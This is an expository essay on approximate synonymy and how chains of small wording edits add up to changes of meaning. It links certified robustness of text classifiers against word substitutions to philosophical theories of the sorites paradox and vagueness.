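# Approximate synonymy and how small edits add up to a change of meaning

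## What it means for an edit to keep the meaning, and how edits combine

Approximate synonymy is the relation between two words, or two texts, whose meanings are close enough for a stated purpose. Editors rely on it when they vary their wording, and so do engineers when they reword a sentence to test whether a program still handles it correctly. But a series of small edits can change a text's meaning even when each edit seems to preserve it.

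The English temperature words *boiling*, *hot*, *warm*, *lukewarm*, *cool* and *cold* show how this happens. In ordinary talk, each can be swapped for the next. Few people would correct someone who called boiling water hot. Dictionary.com defines *lukewarm* as "moderately warm", and bath water that one person calls lukewarm another will call cool. But five replacements in a row turn "The water is boiling" into "The water is cold", which nobody would accept as a rewording. *Scalar Adjective Identification and Multilingual Ranking* (2021) describes such words, called scalar adjectives, as placing the thing they describe at a position on a scale, here temperature. The problem is easy to see on a scale because all the steps go in the same direction.

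### Why near-synonyms do not form groups

Mathematicians call a relation an equivalence relation if it has three properties:

- It is reflexive: every item stands in the relation to itself.
- It is symmetric: if A stands in the relation to B, then B stands in it to A.
- It is transitive: if A stands in the relation to B, and B to C, then A stands in it to C.

"Has the same number of letters as" is an equivalence relation among words. Any such relation sorts its items into separate groups, and within a group every item is related to every other.

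Approximate synonymy is reflexive and symmetric, but not transitive. "Warm" is close in meaning to both "hot" and "lukewarm", but hot water and lukewarm water are plainly different. Near-synonyms therefore can't be divided into separate groups. A boundary anywhere on the temperature scale would separate two neighbouring words that are near-synonyms, and without a boundary "boiling" and "cold" would be in the same group.

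Hauer and Kondrak (2020), in *Synonymy = Translational Equivalence*, make the same point about dictionaries. They call two words absolute synonyms if either can replace the other in any context without changing the meaning, and near-synonyms if this works in some contexts. Only absolute synonymy is transitive. In their example, an accusation is a charge, and a charge can be a cost, but an accusation is not a cost. The meaning changes here because "charge" has two senses, whereas on the temperature scale "warm" keeps a single sense throughout. A check on word senses would therefore catch the change from "accusation" to "cost" but not the change from "boiling" to "cold".

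Allowing only absolute synonyms would keep the relation transitive but leave very few replacements. According to *The power of context* (2026), a study of near-synonyms in Modern Hindi, absolute synonyms are extremely uncommon if they exist at all. Even when a language borrows a word with exactly the meaning of one it already has, the two soon diverge in usage, register or shade of meaning. A useful stock of replacements therefore has to include near-synonyms, and near-synonymy is not transitive.

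### Close enough for what

Whether an edit keeps the meaning depends on what the text is for. Replacing "boiling" with "hot" is acceptable in a review of a spa hotel, but not in instructions for sterilising a baby's bottle.

Researchers who edit texts therefore tend to judge whether an edit keeps the meaning by the task the text is used for. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) alters the questions of standard tests for language models and counts an edit as meaning-preserving if it neither changes the expected answer nor removes information that the answer requires. The edit kept all the crucial information in 99.8% of the cases its judges examined. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) works partly with film reviews, where it seeks substitute words that leave a review's label, positive or negative, unchanged. *perturber*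 (Tran, 2026) catalogues 68 kinds of edit, from new quotation marks to full paraphrase, and proposes no single threshold for all of them, because a changed character and a paraphrase preserve meaning in different senses.

Tying meaning to a task has the advantage that "has the same correct answer as" is transitive, so if each edit in a series keeps the correct answer, the whole series does too, however long it is. But nobody can check every possible edit against the correct answer, so people who compile lists of replacements use nearness of meaning instead, and nearness is not transitive. Suppose the task is to say whether the water would scald a hand. The answer is yes for boiling water and no for cold water, so at least one of the five steps between them must change the answer, although none looks large enough to do so. This is the ancient puzzle of the heap, which the Stanford Encyclopedia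 of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) explains using grains of wheat.

### Chains and accumulation

Edits combine in two ways, and the difference matters for what one does about them.

A chain is a series of words or texts in which each is approximately synonymous with the next. In the simplest case, someone repeatedly replaces a single word, changing "hot" to "warm" and then "warm" to "lukewarm". Whole texts form a chain when someone paraphrases a paraphrase.

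Accumulation is the joint effect of single substitutions at different places in one text. For example, if we start with "Several guests got rather annoyed in the warm room" and replace "several" with "many", "rather" with "very", "annoyed" with "angry" and "warm" with "hot", we get "Many guests got very angry in the hot room". Each replacement is only one step from the original word, but together they turn the mild annoyance of several guests into the strong anger of many. Jia and colleagues give a real case from a program that searches for substitutions that make a classifier fail. The program changed 15 words of one film review, turning "The creature looked very cheesy" into "The creature seemed supremely dorky". The review still mocks the creature, so its label probably still applies, but it is less clear whether the review still makes the same complaint.

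Requiring every replacement to come from the original word's own list can stop a chain of substitutions. "Hot" may then become "warm", but not "lukewarm" unless "lukewarm" is also on the list for "hot". Jia and colleagues adopted this kind of rule because an earlier attack program had allowed several substitutions of the same word, which they thought led to "semantic drift". They fixed each list based on the original sentence and forbade repeated substitution.

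That rule doesn't help with the sentence about the annoyed guests, because every replacement there comes from the original word's list. Preventing accumulation requires either a limit on how many words may change or a check on the finished text as a whole. But a limit on the number of changed words doesn't stop a chain, which can turn "The water is boiling" into "The water is cold" while changing only one word.

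Text-editing software can leave it to users to work out how edits combine. Tran's program applies one edit per call, and a user who wants several feeds the output of each call into the next. Running its synonym edit twice could replace different words, the same word twice, or both. The order of edits can also matter. If the program capitalises each word of "hello world" and then deletes the space, the result is "HelloWorld", but the reverse order gives a different string. Tran used a language model to judge whether the edits keep the meaning, and word-level edits passed 74% of the time. That figure is based on a corpus of six inputs and covers typos and dropped words as well as synonyms. It also measures single edits, so it doesn't directly show how five edits together affect the meaning.

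### Classifiers, substitution tables, budgets and certificates

Stacked edits are a practical problem above all for people who test text classifiers, which are programs that give each text one label from a fixed list, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Swapping one word for a near-synonym can change the label. One classifier that Jia and colleagues tested rated a review negative when it said the writer had finally "found" a movie worse than some other, and positive when it said "discovered" instead.

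A substitution table lists the words that may replace a given word. Jia and colleagues took theirs from an earlier attack method, which represents each word as a point in space, with similar words close together and antonyms far apart. The table allows a word to be replaced by any of its eight nearest neighbours that lie within a set distance. A table made this way need not be symmetric. A word on the edge of a crowded region may have a neighbour in the middle that has eight other words closer to it, so the neighbour can replace the first word, but not the other way round.

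A perturbation set contains all the edited versions of a text on which the classifier is meant to give the same answer. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) define it formally in *S-GBT*. Let S(w) be the list of substitutes for the word w. The perturbation set of a text w₁ … w_N consists of every text w₁′ … w_N′ in which each wᵢ′ is either wᵢ or a member of S(wᵢ). All the words may change at once, so the set grows very fast with the length of the text. If every word has two substitutes, a text of 20 words has 3²⁰ versions, about 3.5 billion. For the film reviews that Jia and colleagues used, the median number of versions was 10³¹.

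A budget is a limit on how many edits, or how much total change, a perturbation set allows. If at most three of those 20 words may change, the number of versions falls from 3.5 billion to 9,921. Bouri and colleagues set no such limit. *Prototype Transformer* (2026), which proposes a new design for language models, uses a small budget in its tests of one to three synonym substitutions per sentence, which it classes as "meaning-preserving" noise.

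A certificate is a proof that a classifier f gives every text x′ in a perturbation set the same label as the original text x, so that f(x′) = f(x). Nobody can run a classifier on 10³¹ reviews, so certified methods calculate limits on its output that hold for the whole set. Certified accuracy is the share of test texts that the classifier labels correctly and for which a certificate exists. Bouri and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 90.7% on a dataset from Yahoo.

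### Who has to specify the set, and what depends on it

Developers need such sets when a program must respond in a fixed way to a question that people can ask in many ways. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, give the example of a chatbot that must disclose that it is not human whenever a user asks. They also mention medical questions, such as whether it is safe to take painkillers with a glass of wine. To certify the part of the chatbot that recognises the question, someone has to specify which wordings count as the same question.

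Auditors face the same problem when they have to judge a set that somebody else has defined. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) note in *SoK*, a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, that the European Union's Digital Services Act and AI Act both create demand for auditable evidence about how systems behave, although neither law names fact-checking systems. Automated fact-checkers routinely match new claims with ones that people have already checked, but Kekatos and colleagues found no stated criterion for when two claims are equivalent.

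People who build benchmarks also have to judge whether an edit keeps the meaning. Romanou and colleagues found that even a single kind of edit changed the relative ranking of models in 63% of cases. This result shows brittleness in the models only if the edited questions still have the same meaning.

A certificate is useful to all of these people only if it covers the right set of edits. The set can be too narrow. Kekatos and colleagues point out that a genuine quotation can mislead badly when it has lost its qualifying sentence. No certificate for word substitutions covers that deletion. The set can also be too wide. Casadio and colleagues describe a language model that had to rephrase "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" and produced "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is no longer a question about what the user is talking to. If the certified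 set includes this rephrasing, the developer has a proof that the classifier will misclassify it.

Even when the set is well chosen, a certificate establishes only that the answer stays constant, not that it is correct, as Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) stress in *Position*. A classifier that gave every text the same label would be certified on every text. Cullen and colleagues worry that the word "guaranteed" leads users to expect more security than the mathematics provides.

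Someone who defines a set of meaning-preserving edits, or judges one, has to decide:

1. whether to accept the tolerance principle, the claim that a small enough change never makes the difference between a word's applying and not applying;
2. where to put the cut-off between close enough and too far, and how to defend a line that could as well lie a little to either side;
3. how to model that threshold, and whether people's actual judgments of paraphrase fit the model;
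4. how to find the chains in a substitution table, and which links to cut;
5. whether to compare each new version with the original or with the version before it, a choice that weighs most when a language model rewrites a text many times over;
6. which method of certification to use, and how it handles many substitutions at once;
7. how many substitutions to allow in one text;
8. how to check that heavily edited texts still mean the same;
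9. what a certificate is worth if chains in the table connect words with opposite meanings.

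## The sorites argument applied to sameness of meaning

Historians usually credit the puzzle of the heap to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC. Philosophers call it the sorites paradox, after *soros*, the Greek word for a heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it as a series of simple premises:

- One grain of wheat does not make a heap.
- If one grain does not make a heap, then two grains do not.
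- If two grains do not make a heap, then three grains do not.
- The premises continue in this way up to a million grains.
- Therefore, a million grains do not make a heap.

Each premise looks true, and the conclusion is plainly false. A parallel argument for edited texts goes like this:

- The original text says what the original said.
- One tolerable edit never changes whether a text still says what the original said.
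- Therefore, no number of tolerable edits changes whether a text still says what the original said.

An edit is tolerable here if a careful reader would accept it as a rewording after comparing the versions just before and just after it. Deleting "not" from a sentence is a small edit but not a tolerable one.

According to the Encyclopedia, a sorites argument needs cases ordered along some dimension, such as the number of grains, that decides whether the word applies. Neighbouring cases must differ only slightly, and the word must be true of the first case and false of the last. The five edits that lead from "The water is boiling" to "The water is cold" meet these conditions, with temperature as the dimension. Unlike heaps, most texts have no single dimension of this kind. Edits can change the meaning in different directions, and a later edit can undo an earlier one, so a long series may end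 close to where it began. But the argument's conclusion is that every series of tolerable edits preserves meaning, and the water sentences are enough to show that it is false.

The argument also works backwards. "The water is cold" does not mean the same as the original, "The water is boiling". If undoing one tolerable edit never changes whether a text means the same as the original, then after undoing all five edits we must conclude that the original does not mean the same as itself.

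In *Wang's Paradox* (1975), the British philosopher Michael Dummett considered whether the fault could lie in the reasoning rather than the premises. He noted that the argument needs only one rule, which lets us conclude B from "A" and "if A, then B". Giving up that rule seemed to him a desperate remedy, because it is part of what "if" means. The argument about the water sentences takes only five steps, so it avoids the complaint one might make about a million grains, that nobody could follow so long a proof.

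### Near sameness, strict sameness and tolerance

Three claims about small edits sound alike, but only one of them produces a paradox.

"Nearly the same as" is not transitive. In an example of Dummett's, a clock's minute hand jumps a tenth of a degree at the end of each second, and an observer can detect a rotation only if it is at least four tenths of a degree. After one, two or three seconds, she cannot tell that the hand has moved from its starting position. After four seconds she can, although she cannot tell the fourth position from the third. Dummett says it is wrong to infer that, because one more jump never makes a detectable difference, a hand that seems unmoved after three seconds must seem unmoved after four. Similarly, suppose a program scores the difference between an original text and each edited version, and accepts any score up to three. If each edit adds one point, the program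 accepts the third version and rejects the fourth without contradiction.

Strict sameness of meaning is transitive. The philosopher Kistler quotes David Armstrong's statement that exact similarity in a particular respect is transitive by logical necessity. Let m(T) be the meaning of a text T. If m(T₀) = m(T₁), m(T₁) = m(T₂) and so on up to m(Tₙ), then m(T₀) = m(Tₙ). So if the first and last texts differ in meaning, at least one step changed the meaning, even if no reader can find it. More than one step can change the meaning. "Hot" and "warm" differ in meaning, as do "warm" and "lukewarm", and every edit in the water series makes a small but real change. Reviewers' reports that they found no change at any step therefore can't outweigh a plain difference between the first and last texts.

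The paradox comes from the tolerance principle, which here is the claim that a tolerable edit never makes the difference between a text's still saying what the original said and its no longer doing so. van Rooij (2011), in *Vagueness, Tolerance and Non-Transitive Entailment*, writes the general form as

for any x and y: (Px ∧ x ∼ y) → Py.

If P is true of x, and y is not noticeably different from x in the relevant respect (x ∼ y), then P is true of y. Let P stand for "still says what the original said", and let x ∼ y mean that one tolerable edit separates x from y. If the original is "The water is boiling", P is true of that sentence and false of "The water is cold", but applying the rule five times leads to the conclusion that P is true of both.

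The corresponding principle would be easy to give up for the clock, because the observer can see the difference at the fourth second, but it is harder to give up for texts. An editor who approves changes one at a time and has already accepted "warm" will struggle to say why "lukewarm" is the word that spoils the sentence. Software can follow the principle even if nobody chose it. A program that accepts every text one tolerable edit away from a text it has already accepted will eventually accept "The water is cold".

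### The case for tolerance

The British philosopher Crispin Wright thought that the way we use vague words rules out a sharp boundary. He rejected the view that they lack one only because nobody has bothered to draw it. *On the Coherence of Vague Predicates* (Wright, 1975) compares the missing boundary, on that view, to a frontier that two neighbouring states have failed to agree on. Nobody can say which step takes a traveller across, but it doesn't follow that every step keeps the traveller in the first country. In Wright's terms, a word is tolerant if there is some amount of change, greater than zero, that is never enough to affect whether the word applies.

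He gave a separate reason for each of several kinds of word:

- "Heap" is a word for rough judgments. If someone asks for a heap of sand, it would be absurd to settle whether they got one by counting grains.
- People learn "red" from examples and later apply it from memory. A change in shade too slight to remember therefore cannot decide whether something is red.
- "Child" carries social consequences. We expect things of adolescents that we don't expect of children, and it would be unfair to base a large difference in duties on a single heartbeat.
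- Colour words are also observational, meaning that we can tell whether they apply just by looking. If two patches look exactly alike, "red" must apply to both or to neither.

Wright wrote about sand, colours and growing up, but most of these reasons have counterparts for texts. People usually judge a rewording by reading it, without measuring anything, and they often rely on their memory of the original. Accusing someone of misreporting is serious, so it seems unfair to base the accusation on a trivial difference in wording. The argument from observation applies least well to texts, because two versions of a contract can seem to most readers to mean the same thing until a lawyer points out a difference that was already there.

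Dummett thought that observational words were inconsistent as well as vague. Suppose a speaker accepts the rule that if she calls one thing red, she must also call red anything she can't distinguish from it in colour. With a long enough series of samples, someone could force her to call a plainly blue object red. In Dummett's view the inconsistency stays hidden because nobody presses the rule that far. He added that "red" could have a consistent use if everybody carried a colour chart and the word meant "indistinguishable from some sample in this part of the chart". The speaker would then compare each object with the chart rather than with the previous object. An editor who keeps checking new versions against the original text does something similar.

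Wright instead concluded from the paradox that following rules is the wrong model for the use of vague words, because people use these words successfully and could hardly do so by obeying contradictory rules. His later chapter *Wang's Paradox* (2007), named after Dummett's paper, criticises the view that vague words are incoherent and argues that competent use of them is in a certain sense "unprincipled".

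Wright's reasons seem to show that a sharp boundary would often be useless or unfair, not that no small change ever matters. Only the second, stronger claim leads to contradiction. His reasons also depend on a word's everyday purposes. Dummett allowed that a court can define an adult as anyone aged 18 or over. Someone who defines a perturbation set can likewise stipulate a limit without claiming that ordinary speakers follow it. Most philosophers reject the tolerance principle, though they disagree about why it seems true and what should replace it.

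### Whether "looks the same as" is transitive

Wright and Dummett relied on the idea that a series of colour patches can run from red to orange with each looking exactly like the next. Delia Graff, who later published as Delia Graff Fara, denied that such a series is possible in *The Phenomena of Vagueness* (1997), and developed the argument into a 2001 article, *Phenomenal continua and the sorites*. A blog post, *Is looking the same as transitive?* (2007), reconstructs its core in numbered steps. If x looks the same as y to someone, then the way x looks to her is identical to the way y looks to her. Identity is transitive, so if x looks the same as y to her, and y looks the same as z, then x looks the same as z.

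Graff supported this with an example adapted from Dummett, an observer with extremely coarse eyesight. In her version, the observer cannot distinguish two clock hands less than 90 degrees apart. A translucent red hand points to twelve o'clock, a yellow one to two and a blue one to four. If the yellow hand looks to be in the same place as the red one, the observer sees a single orange hand. If it also looks to be in the same place as the blue one, she sees a single green hand. But the red and blue hands look to be in different places, so the yellow hand would have to look to be in two places at once. Graff concluded that no such observer could exist. Anyone who thinks that "looks to be in the same place as" is not transitive for ordinary people has to say that ordinary people differ from this observer only in degree. So if the observer is impossible, she argued, the relation must be transitive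 for ordinary people.

Graff also offered an explanation of why the opposite view is so convincing. People imagine comparing the patches two at a time. But patch 15 may look slightly different beside patch 14 than beside patch 16, and then we can't conclude anything about how patches 14 and 16 compare. De Clercq and Horsten (2004) replied in *Perceptual indiscriminability* that Graff had misunderstood what Wright meant by a continuous-looking series, and that our powers of discrimination really are finite. The dispute about looks remains open.

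Graff's argument carries over to meanings only in part. If a reader gives each text one definite reading, and two texts "seem to mean the same" to her only when their readings are identical, then her judgments must be transitive for the reason Graff gives. This supports the transitivity of strict sameness of meaning but not of near-synonymy, because a reader who accepts "warm" for "hot" can still tell the two words apart. Near-synonyms are closer to another of Wright's examples, a series of patches in which each is just distinguishable from the next, and Graff's argument about looks does not apply to that series. Near sameness also does not depend on perception. For example, "within two centimetres of the same height as" is not transitive, whether or not "looks the same as" is.

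Her warning about pairs is useful for anyone who collects judgments of paraphrase. People read "charge" differently beside "accusation" than beside "cost". The same can happen with whole sentences, so a reviewer who approves two successive pairs may have read the middle version differently each time.

### Reports of what someone said

Philosophers have come closest to the problem of edited texts in discussing reports of speech. Dorr and Hawthorne (2011), in *Semantic Plasticity*, start from ordinary reports such as "Five minutes ago, Sally said that salad was delicious". "Delicious" could have had any of a vast number of slightly different meanings. Hawthorne and Dorr (2014), in *Semantic Plasticity and Speech Reports*, explain that it is implausible that a few of these are much better candidates than the rest for what the word means. This suggests that the word's exact meaning depends on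 tiny facts about the world, and so may have shifted in five minutes. If a report is true only when it gives exactly the meaning Sally expressed, even a report in her own words could be false.

One response is that meanings stay fixed over a range of circumstances and then jump. Dorr and Hawthorne object that the location of the jumps would be arbitrary, and that repeating a speaker's words would give a correct report in one situation and an incorrect report in another that is almost identical. They add that if different words shift at different times, even a word-for-word report of a medium-length speech from last year may be incorrect. The more words a speech has, the more likely it is that at least one has shifted, so changes of meaning can add up even when the wording stays the same.

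They compare the problem with a similar one about "equally big". This is an equivalence relation, so two things of minutely different size can't always be equally big. Yet we don't want to conclude that almost nothing is ever determinately as big as anything else.

Another response, defended in *Propositional Profusion and Semantic Plasticity* (Dorr 2011), is that a speaker asserts many similar propositions at once. The paper's examples of similar propositions are that someone is at least 2 metres tall and that they are at least 2.000001 metres tall. On this view, what Sally asserts largely overlaps with what she would have asserted in slightly different circumstances, which can explain how an ordinary report of her words is true.

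Dorr and Hawthorne were comparing uses of the same words in different circumstances, but the idea of overlap can also be tried on edited texts. Suppose the original asserts ten propositions, numbered 0 to 9, and each edit drops the lowest-numbered proposition and adds the next one up. Each version shares nine of its ten propositions with the next. After ten edits, the text asserts propositions 10 to 19 and shares none with the original. Someone who thinks two texts say the same thing when they overlap heavily will accept every edit but deny that the final text says the same thing as the original. These judgments are consistent unless they also hold that whenever one version says the same thing as the original, the next version does too.

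### Replacing sameness with degrees of likeness

In *On Likeness of Meaning* (1949), the American philosopher Nelson Goodman suggested giving up sameness of meaning altogether. He began from the fact that "centaur" and "unicorn" apply to the same things, namely none, but differ in meaning. The difference appears in compounds, because a centaur-picture is not a unicorn-picture. He therefore required that two words with the same meaning apply to the same things, and that all matching compounds formed from them do too.

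No two words pass Goodman's test. The phrase "a couch that is not a sofa" is a couch-description but not a sofa-description, and one can build a similar phrase for any other pair. The test is arguably too strict, since the phrase seems to reveal a difference in wording more than in what "couch" and "sofa" mean. But if Goodman is right, every substitution changes the meaning, so a rule that permits only exact synonyms would permit no substitutions.

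Treating sameness of meaning as a matter of degree avoids the contradiction. The premise that one edit never changes whether the text says the same thing becomes the premise that one edit makes its meaning only slightly less like the original. That can be true of every edit even if the edits together change the meaning a lot. But a perturbation set must either include a text or leave it out, so whoever defines the set still has to decide how much likeness is enough. Goodman thought people make such decisions all the time. When they say two terms mean the same, they usually mean that the terms are alike enough for the discussion at hand.

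## What theories of vagueness say about choosing a cut-off

Philosophers disagree about where the sorites argument goes wrong, and their answers suggest different ways of limiting a series of edits. They wrote mostly about heaps, colours and tall people, so the advice here for edited texts is an inference from their theories.

To compare the theories, suppose a text reads "The water is at 100 °C" and each edit lowers the figure by one degree, so after 100 edits it reads "The water is at 0 °C". Readers only want to know whether the water is hot, so a version is acceptable if it still describes hot water. No single edit seems to matter, but the last version is clearly unacceptable.

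### A sharp line that nobody can find

Epistemicists believe that vague words have sharp boundaries that we cannot discover. On this view, there is a lowest temperature at which water counts as hot. Suppose it is 54 °C. Then the premise "If water at 54 °C is hot, water at 53 °C is hot" is false, and solving the paradox requires no new logic.

The British philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that the boundary depends on how speakers are disposed to use the word. Nobody knows all those dispositions, or the rule by which they fix the boundary. He adds that inexact knowledge needs a margin for error, because we can know that a word applies to one case only if it also applies to cases that differ very slightly. Someone who calls water at 54 °C hot is right, but only by luck. In van Rooij's notation, the principle is

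(□Px ∧ x ∼ y) → Py,

where □Px means that we know x to be P. The tolerance principle has Px in place of □Px, and the two are easy to confuse. But Williamson's principle can't drive a sorites argument. It leads only to the conclusion that y is P, and to apply it again we would have to know that y is P.

The margin is larger when knowledge is less exact. If the boundary is at 54 °C and readers can place it to within one degree, the lowest temperature they can know to be hot is 55 °C. If they can place the boundary only to within five degrees, that temperature is 59 °C.

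Many philosophers find it hard to believe that ordinary usage could fix such a precise boundary. In a borderline case, speakers are as reluctant to call the water hot as to call it not hot, so usage seems to favour neither answer. Williamson replies that truth and falsity are not symmetrical, because a statement is false whenever it is not true. If usage is evenly balanced, the statement is therefore false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another difficulty. We could recognise the right rule for deriving boundaries from usage only by checking that it gave the right boundaries, so the rule seems unknowable too.

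An epistemicist who had to define a perturbation set would put the limit well above any temperature that might be the true boundary, perhaps at 65 °C. The set would then leave out some acceptable versions but would be very unlikely to include an unacceptable one. The Stoics seem to have similarly advised people who were questioned about each case in turn to stop saying "yes" well before the last case where that was the right answer.

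Zardini (2008), in *Living on the Slippery Slope*, objects that "comfortably before" is vague too. Someone who stops at 65 °C must believe that 65 °C lies within the comfortable range. To be safe in that belief, she must keep away from the edges of that range, then from the edges of the smaller range that remains, and so on until nothing is left. This is a serious problem for someone whose every answer has to be a justified judgment, but it seems less serious for someone who stipulates a limit, because she needs a figure that is high enough and doesn't have to show that it is the right place to stop.

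### Every admissible way of drawing the line

Supervaluationists think that usage leaves the boundary unsettled. On their view, there are many admissible ways of making "hot" precise, and a statement is true only if it is true on all of them. Suppose the lowest hot temperature can admissibly be set at any whole degree from 45 °C to 60 °C. Then it is true that water at 70 °C is hot, false that water at 30 °C is hot, and neither true nor false that water at 50 °C is hot.

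The general premise, that hot water is always still hot when it is one degree cooler, is false on every admissible boundary, so it is false, even though no single step is false. The step "If water at 50 °C is hot, water at 49 °C is hot" is false only on the boundary that makes 50 °C the lowest hot temperature, so it is neither true nor false. This is meant to explain why the general premise is convincing, since nobody can point to a step where it clearly fails.

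On this theory, it is true that some temperature is the lowest hot one, because this holds on every admissible boundary, but there is no particular temperature that it is true to call the lowest. Critics say that this brings back the sharp boundary the theory was supposed to avoid. Supervaluationists reply that a sharp boundary would require one particular temperature to be the lowest hot one on every admissible boundary, and none is. Rosanna Keefe, who defends the theory, admits that this consequence is counterintuitive but thinks that the theory as a whole does better than its rivals. Which boundaries are admissible may itself be vague, in which case the band of unsettled temperatures has no sharp edges.

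A supervaluationist would sort edited texts into acceptable, unacceptable and undecided, and put only the acceptable ones in the perturbation set. In the water series, this means using the strictest admissible boundary, 60 °C. The method excludes more when texts can change in several ways at once. Suppose one reasonable standard forbids any change of tone but allows small changes of fact, while another does the reverse. Only texts that meet both standards can go in the set, which rules out any change of tone or fact.

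### Small losses that add up

Degree theorists hold that a statement can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. Each premise of the sorites argument is then very nearly true, but not wholly true. A common rule for "if A, then B", named after the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz, appears in *Comparing Some Substructural Strategies Dealing with Vagueness* (Cobreros, Egré and colleagues, 2016):

v(A → B) = min(1, 1 − v(A) + v(B)).

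Here v(A) is the degree to which A is true. The conditional "if A, then B" is wholly true if B is at least as true as A. Otherwise, its degree of truth is 1 minus the amount by which v(A) exceeds v(B).

Suppose it is wholly true that water at 100 °C is hot, and every conditional in the series is true to degree 0.99 or more. Each step can then lower the degree of truth by at most 0.01. After 60 steps, when the text gives the temperature as 40 °C, the rule guarantees only that the degree of truth is at least 1 − (60 × 0.01) = 0.40. After 100 steps, the guaranteed minimum is 0.

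Another approach treats 0.99 as the share of the degree that survives each step. The losses then multiply, and after 60 steps the degree is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 0.55. The choice between the two rules makes little difference if one insists on a high degree of truth, but more if one is lenient:

| Lowest degree accepted | Steps allowed if losses add | Steps allowed if losses multiply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 10 |
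| 0.75 | 25 | 28 |
| 0.50 | 50 | 68 |

These limits assume the worst case. Real edits may lose less than 0.01 each, or undo one another.

Degree theorists disagree about whether the sorites argument has faulty premises or faulty reasoning. Some call an argument valid if wholly true premises always give a wholly true conclusion. The sorites argument is valid by that test, but its premises are not wholly true. Machina (1976) required instead that the conclusion be at least as true as the least true premise. The argument fails this test at its second step, where two premises true to degree 0.99 give a conclusion true only to degree 0.98.

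Cobreros and colleagues point out that one can state the paradox without using "if". The premise becomes "It is not the case that water at 50 °C is hot and water at 49 °C is not". Suppose the two temperatures are hot to degrees 0.50 and 0.49. On the usual rules, "not" subtracts a degree from 1 and "and" takes the lower of two degrees, so the new premise is true only to degree 0.50. It sounds just as convincing as the old one, but we can no longer explain this by saying it is nearly true. One way out is to let degrees behave like probabilities, as Igor Douven and Lieven Decock have suggested for a theory of Dorothy Edgington's. The chance that 50 °C is hot and 49 °C is not would then be 0.01, and the premise would be true to degree 0.99 again.

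Critics also ask where the numbers come from, and whether all statements can be ranked by how true they are. Two reddish patches may differ in hue and brightness, so that neither is redder than the other. Two edited texts can be hard to rank for the same reason if one changes the tone and the other changes a fact. Dominic Hyde avoids part of this difficulty by treating the numbers as a formal device, without claiming that truth has degrees.

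A degree theorist would limit the number of steps or, if the steps differ in size, the total loss. Either limit depends heavily on the estimate for a single step. For someone who adds the losses and requires a degree of truth of at least 0.90, lowering the estimate for each edit from 0.99 to 0.98 reduces the number of allowed steps from ten to five.

### A line that moves

Contextualists think the boundary of a vague word shifts with the situation. Hans Kamp proposed the first theory of this kind in 1981. In his theory, a context consists of the sentences a speaker has already accepted. A speaker who has just accepted that water at 54 °C is hot must, in that context, also accept that water at 53 °C is hot. Each step is therefore true in its own context. The general premise, that water one degree cooler than hot water is always hot, is false because anyone who added it to the context would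 have to both affirm and deny the same sentence.

Diana Raffman (1994) described what happens to someone who goes down the series one case at a time. Suppose this person says "hot" at 55, 54 and 53 °C and switches to "not hot" at 52 °C. At that moment she would also call water at 53 or 54 °C not hot, so she never treats two neighbours differently at the same time. Delia Graff Fara's explanation is that fine distinctions take effort. For someone choosing a cherry tree for the yard, it isn't worth the effort to distinguish two trees of nearly the same height, least of all while she is considering them both, so the boundary never lies between the two trees she is comparing.

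A common complaint is that this explains why people find each step convincing, while the paradox is about temperatures. One possible reply is that the idea of a slight difference is already partly psychological. Van Rooij poses a dilemma that matters more to someone defining a perturbation set. If the context keeps shifting until the last pair, ice-cold water turns out to be hot, but if it stops shifting earlier, there is a boundary between two adjacent temperatures. Fara accepted that there is always a boundary and used the shifts to explain why nobody finds it.

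A published perturbation set has to be the same for every reader, so a contextualist would fix the purpose and the comparison cases before asking anyone for judgments. Taking a reviewer through the series once and setting the limit where she changed her mind would be a mistake, because a moment later she would set it higher.

Haim Gaifman's version of contextualism, which van Rooij summarises, offers a more definite hint about where to draw the line. Gaifman thought a vague word is usable only where a clear gap separates the things it applies to from the rest. If the only temperatures in question are 95, 80, 30 and 20 °C, a line between 80 and 30 does not separate any temperatures that are close together. If a list of substitutes has a gap like this, that is a natural place for the cut-off.

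### Valid steps that may not be strung together

Some philosophers keep the tolerance principle and give up something else. Cobreros, Egré and colleagues (2012), in *Tolerant, Classical, Strict*, drop the assumption that valid steps always add up to a valid argument. They start from the line that someone might draw if she had to draw a sharp one, and from a relation of similarity that need not be transitive. Suppose the line makes 54 °C the lowest hot temperature, and two temperatures are similar if they differ by no more than one degree. There are then two further standards of truth:

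- Water is strictly hot if every similar temperature is on the hot side of the line.
- Water is tolerantly hot if at least one similar temperature is on the hot side of the line.

Water is therefore strictly hot from 55 °C and tolerantly hot from 53 °C upwards. At 53 and 54 °C it is borderline, meaning both tolerantly hot and tolerantly not hot.

In the logic that Cobreros and colleagues prefer, an argument is valid if strictly true premises always give a conclusion that is at least tolerantly true. From "Water at 55 °C is hot" we can infer that water at 54 °C or 53 °C is hot, but not water at 52 °C, which is a third step away. If 55 °C is strictly hot, 54 °C must be on the hot side of the line. Because 53 °C is similar to 54 °C, it is then at least tolerantly hot. Nothing guarantees the same for 52 °C. Each single step is valid wherever it occurs, but the steps can't be chained indefinitely,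 because a conclusion that is only tolerantly true can't serve as a premise for the next step.

This logic keeps the rule that lets us infer B from "A" and "if A, then B". Dummett thought abandoning that rule would be desperate. The argument is valid when the tolerance principle is used as a premise, but the principle is only tolerantly true, which doesn't meet the standard for premises.

Zardini also restricts how inferences can be chained together, and illustrates this with ordinary reasoning about probabilities. If Al was born in Little Italy, it is reasonable to infer that he is a native speaker of Italian. If he is a native speaker of Italian, it is reasonable to infer that he was born in Italy. But it is not reasonable to infer that he was born in Italy from the fact that he was born in Little Italy. *A model of tolerance* (Zardini, 2008) shows that in a suitable logic one can consistently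 say that a word has clear cases on both sides and no sharp boundary between them.

Dummett objected that proof requires the ability to chain inferences. Cobreros and colleagues answer with a proof procedure that shows exactly which conclusions follow from which premises in their logic. They acknowledge as a limitation that their models treat similarity as precise, so the borderline region itself has sharp edges.

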